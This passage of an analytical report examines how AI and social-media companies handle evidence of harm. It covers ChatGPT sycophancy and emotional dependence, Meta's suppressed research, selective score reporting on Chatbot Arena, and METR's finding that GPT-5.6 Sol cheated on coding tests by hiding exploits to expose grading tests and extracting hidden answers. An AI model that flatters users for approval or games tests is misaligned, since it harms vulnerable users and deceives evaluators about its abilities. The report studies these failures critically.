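In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary users. They surveyed 1,743 very heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode (a spoken version of ChatGPT) and 2,333 randomly chosen users of it. They also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them, to detect emotional cues such as pet names or requests for support. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users in the main analysis rarely or never triggered a given classifier. Among the top tenth of users, the cues appeared regularly, and for a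 few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

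After adjustment for starting levels, participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less, depended on it more and showed more signs of compulsive use. The largest coefficient on daily use was for emotional dependence, 0.10 on a five-point scale; for loneliness it was 0.03 on a four-point scale. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic, not the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

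The experiment provides little evidence about the kind of user who later worried OpenAI. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, whereas some people in the Times investigation talked with ChatGPT for many hours a day. The researchers also did not compare a sycophantic model with a candid one. The closest condition was the engaging voice, and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a public summary written jointly with MIT, reported that this voice had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

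That summary's first finding was that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The link between extended daily use and worse outcomes came further down, with a proper warning that it was a correlation. "Rare" was accurate as a share of conversations, but even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The summary softened the results mildly at most, since OpenAI published the full results with it.

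The paper by Phang and colleagues is more awkward for OpenAI because its introduction describes "social reward hacking", in which a model may exploit human social cues, for instance through sycophancy, to raise its preference ratings. OpenAI's own researchers had described the failure in print about a month before the company launched HH without a test for it. They had not tested HH, so the paper is not evidence of a hidden result, but it does rule out ignorance of the danger as the reason OpenAI had no test for it.

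### What Reddit could have revealed

Outsiders also had some evidence. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network that can find recurring themes in text without anyone specifying them, and had a language model label the posts.

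Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers do not claim that GPT-4o caused the change, because OpenAI released other features, including memory, around the same time.

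They then asked how early someone could have noticed. Their monitoring method learns the themes from the posts available up to a given date and then checks each day's new posts. It raises an alert if a chosen theme has grown more than 5% above its historical level, and limits the chance of ever raising a false alert to 10%. The earliest alert for the therapy theme came on October 29, 2024, six months before HH.

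That date is a best case, because the team chose the therapy theme by hand in 2026, knowing what had happened. With themes learned only from posts up to March 2023, the method never raised an alert, and a broader theme of medical and psychological advice would have raised one later. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more educated than the public. And people may turn to a chatbot for comfort because it is good at giving it, so a rise in such posts is a reason to test for sycophancy but not evidence of it.

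In August 2024, OpenAI included about 300 words on emotional reliance in GPT-4o's system card, with examples of testers' language that might suggest they were forming a bond with the model. OpenAI had therefore publicly named the risk before the alert, but had not reported how common the behavior was or whether it was growing. As their own appendix shows, Dai and colleagues go a little too far in describing October 2024 as months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged this impact.

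It is unclear how much OpenAI knew by then. In August 2025 Altman wrote that the company had been tracking this kind of use closely "for the past year or so". If it had usage figures from late 2024 that showed the same rise, part of the gap existed because OpenAI didn't publish them. But according to the Times, OpenAI had not studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the MIT collaboration began that fall, so there may have been little to publish.

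### GPT-5 and Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users hated the change. In the week after the launch, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's economists had estimated that about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues. The company soon gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. When it later announced the model's retirement, it explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to other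 models (OpenAI, 2026).

This is a clear example of the commercial problem. OpenAI lost goodwill among some of its most attached users when it made ChatGPT less sycophantic, as one would expect from the experiments on why people prefer flattery.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let users choose friendlier personalities.

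OpenAI did not publish the goal, but few companies publish internal growth targets, and a target is not a finding about how a model behaves. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company wants ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows the product is useful. The Code Orange memo is good evidence that staff had a product incentive to make the model more appealing, but it is not evidence that they made it more sycophantic to meet the goal, and the reporting does not include that claim.

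Altman then declared a "code red" in December, Fortune (2025) reported. The Wall Street Journal's account of the code red, quoted at length in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, gave new details of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. The company showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained on which one they preferred. Staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. People may have liked these versions for good reasons that such tests miss, like a clearer or kinder style, but the result shows that approval can rise a lot while measured ability barely improves.

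### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but let business and education customers keep using it inside custom chatbots until April 3 (OpenAI, 2026). The official reason was declining traffic, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that officials gave another reason in internal meetings, saying they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. The same reporting credits GPT-4o with large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

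If the Journal is right, the company softened its explanation here too, by giving the public the less embarrassing of two true reasons. It was not hiding a secret, though, because Altman had said in a public question session the previous October that GPT-4o was harming some users in ways they did not want.

Some people were grateful for the model, including a man who told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Others blame it for serious harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the model made things worse, because reporters hear mostly about people for whom something went wrong. By the time OpenAI retired the model, a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and a killing.

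### The states go to court

State governments have since begun asking for the records. In June 2026, Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reported that the New York attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on topics including how it keeps users engaged and its models' tendency toward sycophancy. According to Fortune (2026), several states were behind the inquiry, and OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". Florida sued the company the same month, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

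On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical, so one should not count them as eight separate investigations. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without foundation that its products were safe. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to The Standard's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

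According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders. The suits may also describe an older product. Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* notes that all of the incidents could predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is much safer, and Common Sense Media has said that some of its protections don't work as intended.

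The states still have to prove their claims, but on sycophancy, the evidence from 2025 supports part of what they allege. OpenAI rewarded user approval, tracked return rates and launched HH, which did well on both, despite the doubts of the team responsible for the model's tone. But OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew HH within days despite its good numbers. OpenAI seems more likely to have failed to check what its metrics were rewarding than to have set out to flatter people. Its decision to keep GG is harder to explain this way, because Altman had by then said publicly that GG was too sycophantic.

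### What the launch records could have shown

An outsider with OpenAI's A/B data and launch records in the week before April 25 would have seen approval and daily returns rising together, a warning from the team that knew the model's tone best, and no test for sycophancy, which the company's own rules discouraged. That would have been enough reason to ask for such a test before launch. If the outsider could also run HH, they could have tested it themselves and would very likely have caught the sycophancy, which users were mocking within a day or two of launch.

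The outsider would have needed the model's answers as well as the A/B numbers, because people also approve of a better model and return to it more often. HH combined changes to feedback, memory and data, so the outsider would also have needed results for versions with only some of the changes to find out which had raised the return rate. Some of these results should have existed, since OpenAI had tested changes individually, but as the example of the two weights shows, changes can look fine in separate tests and still cause problems when combined.

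An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions. If OpenAI compared HH with GG, which was itself a flattering model, the result would have understated how sycophantic HH was. A fixed test with known right answers would avoid this problem, as would a comparison with a much older version.

Rare harms would have been even harder to detect. OpenAI later reported that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update doubled that rate, a test with 5,000 users of each version would be expected to include three or four cases on the old model and seven on the new, a difference that could easily be chance. Having an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 34,000 users of each version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI had enough users for such a test, but it would also have needed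 to search conversations for signs of distress, which it was not doing. Even a large test would have missed harm that built up over months if it lasted only a few days.

The April update, HH, was so extreme that the public caught the flattery in a weekend without any access to internal records. The earlier version, GG, had been flattering people since late March without a comparable outcry, and it became the default again after the rollback. Outside access to GG's records might therefore have done more good than access to HH's.

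## Meta's internal research on harm to users

OpenAI had tracked return rates for about two years when it launched HH. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, has optimized for similar metrics for well over a decade. It also hired researchers to study the effects on users, and leaks and lawsuits have made much of their work public. That makes Meta the best documented case of how a company handles bad news about its own metrics. But a whistleblower and plaintiffs' lawyers selected most of the public documents, and they had reason to choose the most damaging ones.

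### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Facebook would rank posts by how likely they were to start "meaningful social interactions". He said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that the company was also worried about its business because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017.

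The Journal described the point system that staff used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. In an invented example, a photo of a new baby that gets 200 likes and 5 substantial comments would earn 350 points before multipliers, while a post attacking a politician that gets 40 likes, 30 angry reactions and 20 substantial comments would earn 790.

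Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had shifted toward negative posts because those spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. This is very close to reward hacking, except that people did much of the adapting, by watching what spread and writing more of it.

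Facebook did cut the weight of the angry reaction in steps, reaching zero in September 2020, according to The Washington Post. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The weighting seems to have brought the company no benefit, yet it lasted about three years. Staff who expect a safety change to reduce engagement may delay it even when it would have no such effect.

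Facebook had announced the ranking change, but outsiders learned the weights and the researchers' findings only because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages and gave them to the Journal, regulators and Congress in 2021.

Haugen's documents also covered Instagram's effect on teenagers. In one survey, a fifth of teenagers said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. A stronger claim appeared on one slide: "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". On another, the figure was 32%, and it applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Both slides appear in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that six school districts filed against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. Meta was right that such surveys don't establish cause, but it made this point in annotations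 that it published only after the leak. One of the researchers complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus".

### Project Mercury

The districts' brief, unsealed in November 2025, describes an experiment that could have provided stronger evidence about whether the apps cause harm. In late 2019 Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who kept using them as usual. It hired the survey company Nielsen and intended to combine surveys with usage data from the apps and from participants' phones. Staff called the study Project Mercury and thought it was much better designed than the published research.

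In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that negative press coverage had biased participants' answers. Some staff doubted this explanation, and Nick Clegg, then a senior policy executive, asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage. Another employee worried that if Meta kept the results quiet and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were bad.

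Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In a fuller reply covered by Legal Reader, Stone described the work as a pilot that had failed to overcome expectation effects. This objection is serious because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who believe it is bad for them may report feeling better because of that belief alone. But Meta's scientists would have known this when they designed the study, and the company could have published the pilot and explained its flaws.

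The finding was probably less dramatic than the tobacco comparison suggests. In a later experiment, people deactivated Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. Their happiness, anxiety and depression improved by an average of 0.038 standard deviations across the two platforms. Reason (2025) reports that this is like 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". It also quotes a psychologist who considers effects below about 0.21 hard to distinguish from noise. An average this small could still hide larger effects on a few people.

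That experiment came out of a partnership between Meta and outside academics, which Meta allowed to go ahead in the same year that it halted Mercury. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) explains that the company had no authority to restrict the partnership's findings, favorable or not. The comparison is imperfect because Mercury was a pilot rather than a finished study. Still, the academics' unflattering result reached the public because Meta had given up its veto in advance, whereas Mercury's became public only through a lawsuit. Meta could decline to offer the same terms again. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Michael Wagner, who observed the partnership, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

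The plaintiffs also allege that Meta lied to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether the company could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with depression or anxiety. Meta answered no. Mercury's pilot doesn't directly contradict this, because it wasn't a study of teenage girls. But Meta had usage logs and had surveyed teenagers about their moods, so it's hard to see why it couldn't have looked for a correlation.

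### Published numbers and internal ones

Meta published regular statistics on harmful content. In one report, it gave an upper limit of 0.05% for material that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. In an internal survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% said they had seen self-harm or suicide content in the past week. The school districts present the 0.05% figure as misleading, and a former employee testified that Meta's public data gave a "deliberately incomplete picture".

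Both figures could be accurate, because the public one is a share of views and the internal one is a share of people. Someone who sees 140 posts a week, each with a 0.05% chance of breaking the rule, has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does. The survey may also have counted posts that upset people without breaking any rule. But a parent would care more about the share of children who see such material, and Meta published the share of views instead. OpenAI made a similar choice when it described emotional conversations as rare.

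A legal duty to report has not solved this problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and take effective measures against them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the resulting public reports by Meta and TikTok with documents from the American lawsuits. The reports listed safety tools, such as reminders to take a break, but gave no figures for how well they worked, and the law had not made the companies publish any. The companies' internal data showed that often fewer than 2% of minors used such tools. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would ignore an optional break reminder.

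### Testimony, verdicts and a settlement

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research*, critics charge that Meta ordered researchers to delete evidence of children being sexually propositioned and stopped collecting data that showed children under 10 using its products. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. The number of approved studies doesn't show whether researchers could record and keep what they found. If Meta did order evidence deleted, that is worse than leaving a study unpublished, because an auditor can't find deleted evidence.

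Other former employees have testified in the lawsuits. Joshua Simons, who worked on AI research at Facebook, said in a deposition that when a proposal that would reduce engagement reached Zuckerberg, the decision favored engagement over safety. In July 2026, the former engineering director Arturo Béjar told a Tennessee jury that Meta had restricted the findings of a large study of young Instagram users, according to *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026).

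Two juries had already ruled against Meta in March. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about its safety, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The New Mexico verdict is more relevant to underreporting because it concerned what Meta told the public, but neither verdict establishes why Meta stopped Project Mercury.

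The states' own case against Meta went to trial in federal court on August 18. MLex (2026) reported that the judge ruled Meta had improperly blacked out parts of documents in which its lawyers gave business advice. American law lets companies withhold legal advice but not business advice from a lawyer. Without that ruling, Meta could have hidden discussions of its products by including a lawyer in them.

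Meta and the states settled eight days into the trial, though Meta denies the states' allegations. Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which drops to one hour if other platforms join. According to Scientific American, it also agreed to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and match that sum, though the states put the maximum at $17 billion. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets the conditional payments as a way to reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage if the other platforms don't join. A company that reports its faults when its competitors don't faces the same disadvantage.

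The settlement also gives Meta an outside auditor. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the auditor has "expansive access to information and resources", reports regularly and may take concerns to the attorneys general. A court order would bar Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. These terms were subject to court approval. Scientific American adds that a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online.

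These terms would have helped with some of the earlier problems, because an auditor with that access could learn that almost nobody used a safety tool Meta was advertising, and could tell the states. But the auditor's job is to check compliance with the settlement, and California's announcement doesn't mention any right for the auditor to publish or any duty for Meta to release studies like Mercury. The public might still have to wait for the states to act.

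### Whether lawsuits discourage research

Plaintiffs could quote Meta's internal research only because Meta had done it, and Zuckerberg saw this risk well before the trials. In 2021, after the Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram and teenage girls, he suggested to two senior colleagues that Meta do less of this research, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* (2026). He gave Apple as an example, saying it "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", according to a longer extract published by Digitpatrox. Colleagues discussed outsourcing sensitive research or disbanding some teams, but favored centralizing the research, according to Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

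Meta kept studying harm to users after its earlier research was exposed. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and in 2023 it began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. But the second study started only after what an internal document called a "senior leadership-level legal escalation", and one employee objected to giving it a cute acronym because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. The districts allege that Meta never disclosed the results. On this evidence, exposure made Meta more guarded about its research.

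The 2026 verdicts may give other companies more reason to restrict internal research. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warns companies' lawyers that every internal debate about engagement features is now potential evidence. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes growing concern that companies will cut sensitive research or limit access to internal data.

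However, the lesson depends on what a company did wrong. Meta lost in New Mexico partly because it misled the public, and publishing its findings would have weakened that claim. But in a negligence case, a published finding can show that the company knew of a danger. Ignorance isn't a safe defense either, because courts can also ask what a careful company would have found out. Liability therefore discourages secret research more than published research, but a company's lawyers may still prefer no research at all.

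### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Like an AI company that sells ads or subscriptions, Meta benefits when people keep using its products, and its internal records contain the best evidence of harm to users. The comparison is weaker for AI companies that sell mostly to businesses.

AI companies also publish more about their products' faults, as OpenAI did in its studies with MIT and Anthropic did when it reported the guessed login credentials. CNBC, as quoted by Currier, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in researchers after Meta had begun restricting its own. But Meta and its peers had once hired researchers for much the same reason, to show that they took the risks of their inventions seriously. The AI companies may stop being so open after their first big losses in court.

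Those losses could come sooner than Meta's did, because American law largely shielded platforms for decades from liability for what their users posted, whereas a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) makes this point in discussing the legal bills Meta now faces. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) finds that suits against OpenAI and Google make the same core argument about harmful design as those against Meta.

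The biggest difference from Instagram is that outsiders can test an AI model. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery in 11 models by sending them prompts. An Instagram feed is harder to test because it depends on each user's history. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta has also blocked researchers from collecting data and disabled some of their accounts. Researchers linked to New York University still supplied evidence for the New Mexico trial, according to NYU CCS's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). Testing a chatbot, though, doesn't show how months of use affect a person. To learn that, researchers need usage data and long studies of real users, as they do with Instagram.

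Fear of lawsuits is likely to affect research on sycophancy more than research on cheating. Engineers need logs of a coding model's attempts and scores to make the model work, and those logs can contain evidence of cheating whether or not anyone wants it. But a company can ship a chatbot without studying lonely users, so it can decline to commission a study if it fears the findings.

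## Scores that rise when a model cheats: Chatbot Arena and GPT-5.6 Sol

A company that looks closely for cheating in its coding model's logs may have to give up a good score. Developers announce new models with tables of test results, and customers who can't try every model use those results to choose. This gives companies a product incentive, separate from engagement, to report high scores. A score can rise because the model improved, because it cheated, or because the company tested many versions and published only the best.

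### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Two PhD students at Berkeley launched it in 2023 as a side project, according to Contrary Research. Within two years it was the leaderboard that the AI industry and the press watched most closely.

The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On Arena's scale, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B,

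P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

These votes are a proxy for quality, like the thumbs-up ratings that helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. Voters often can't check whether a confident answer is right, and Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies as better. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled people who had tried the released model and found it worse than some lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a different version, tuned for conversation.

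### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had also tested many versions on the site before choosing one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that developers were testing in secret, they also collected about 5,800 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, just before the Llama 4 release. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43.

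A developer could see the private scores, publish the highest-scoring variant and withdraw the rest. This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus some luck, because a limited number of people vote on it. If the luck follows a bell curve, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true rating. The chance that at least one of 27 variants does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants is rated 2.0 standard deviations above its true rating.

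The number of votes determines how many points that is worth. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known, and nobody votes for a tie, the standard deviation of its rating is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| Votes per variant | Standard deviation of the rating | Average gain from publishing the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
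| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 7 points |

Singh and colleagues checked the effect on the real site by entering the same small model twice, under two names, without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

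Their simulation is less convincing. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily and that this spread determines the result. LMArena puts the real gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The formula behind the table gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible, and the paper's larger gains require variants that differ a good deal in how much voters like them.

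LMArena also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not meaningfully differ. That is correct, but a developer who is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

### Luck and fit

The operators' best argument is that inflation from luck is temporary, because a released model keeps collecting votes and its rating drifts back toward its true value. But a company announces its ranking at launch, when luck inflates the rating most.

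Fresh votes do not remove the other advantage of testing 27 variants. If one variant really does please voters more than the rest, it will keep its lead however many votes come in. LMArena considers this a good thing because a benchmark should help developers find their best model, but this process finds the model that is best at winning votes. Keeping the variant with the most approval is a crude kind of training on approval, and it can favor the same flattering habits.

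Singh and colleagues have some evidence that models can improve at Arena without improving much elsewhere. They trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this shouldn't be read as a gain on the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The result still suggests that a model can learn from Arena data what Arena users ask and like.

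The luck calculation applies less well to leaderboards that use a fixed test. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) point out that variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so they give a developer fewer chances to get lucky than the same number of unrelated models would. In their examples, 27 variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Different people vote on each Arena variant, so the luck there is probably closer to independent. Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses a fixed test. In 391 of those pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming nobody had tested variants in secret.

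The site's rules allowed Meta to test many variants and publish the score of only one, but its silence about the others is still underreporting. The usual economic models of disclosure handle this case badly because they assume readers can see that a company has said nothing and grow suspicious. Arena's readers saw a score for Llama 4 and had no reason to think that at least 26 others existed.

### The operator becomes a seller

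The dispute over who knew the rules is hard to settle. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favored a few companies. LMArena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if the site had capacity. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the site, and they acknowledge in the paper that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI.

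LMArena later changed its rules. The new policy states that every developer may test multiple variants, and LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Those votes correct for a score that was high by luck. But developers still receive their private results and can withdraw a model, so readers don't learn how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for instance at three per developer.

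Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project, became a company in 2025 and that September started selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including developers it ranks. It now has customers who would prefer a flattering ranking and would rather not publish their failures. It also has a strong reason to resist them, because nobody would pay for evaluations from a ranking people didn't trust. Singh and colleagues' data end before the sales began, so they can't show whether the sales have affected any score.

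### Three estimates for one model

On Arena, the company picks the flattering result, but an AI agent taking a coding test can produce one itself by cheating. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted the cheating.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon". It records how long tasks take skilled people, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

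Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, passes by cheating in five and fails in two. The table shows its success rate under each way of counting, along with what METR obtained for Sol.

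| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 3 of 5, or 60% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10, or 80% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the example, a 30% success rate would put the time horizon below 16 hours. With an 80% success rate, the curve would still be above 50%, so METR would have to extend it to longer tasks to estimate the horizon. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, is mostly extrapolation.

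Discarding the runs made this shortage worse because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. That is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Each way of counting is also likely to be biased. If METR counts cheating as failure, a model that could have done the task honestly looks as if it couldn't. If it counts cheating as success, the model gets credit for copying. Thaman found that models cheat more when honest work takes longer, so if METR throws out the runs with cheating, the remaining runs may come disproportionately from tasks that Sol found easy.

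METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Undetected cheating on those other benchmarks would have made Sol look stronger than it was, so it would not undermine the conclusion that Sol fell short of a dangerous level.

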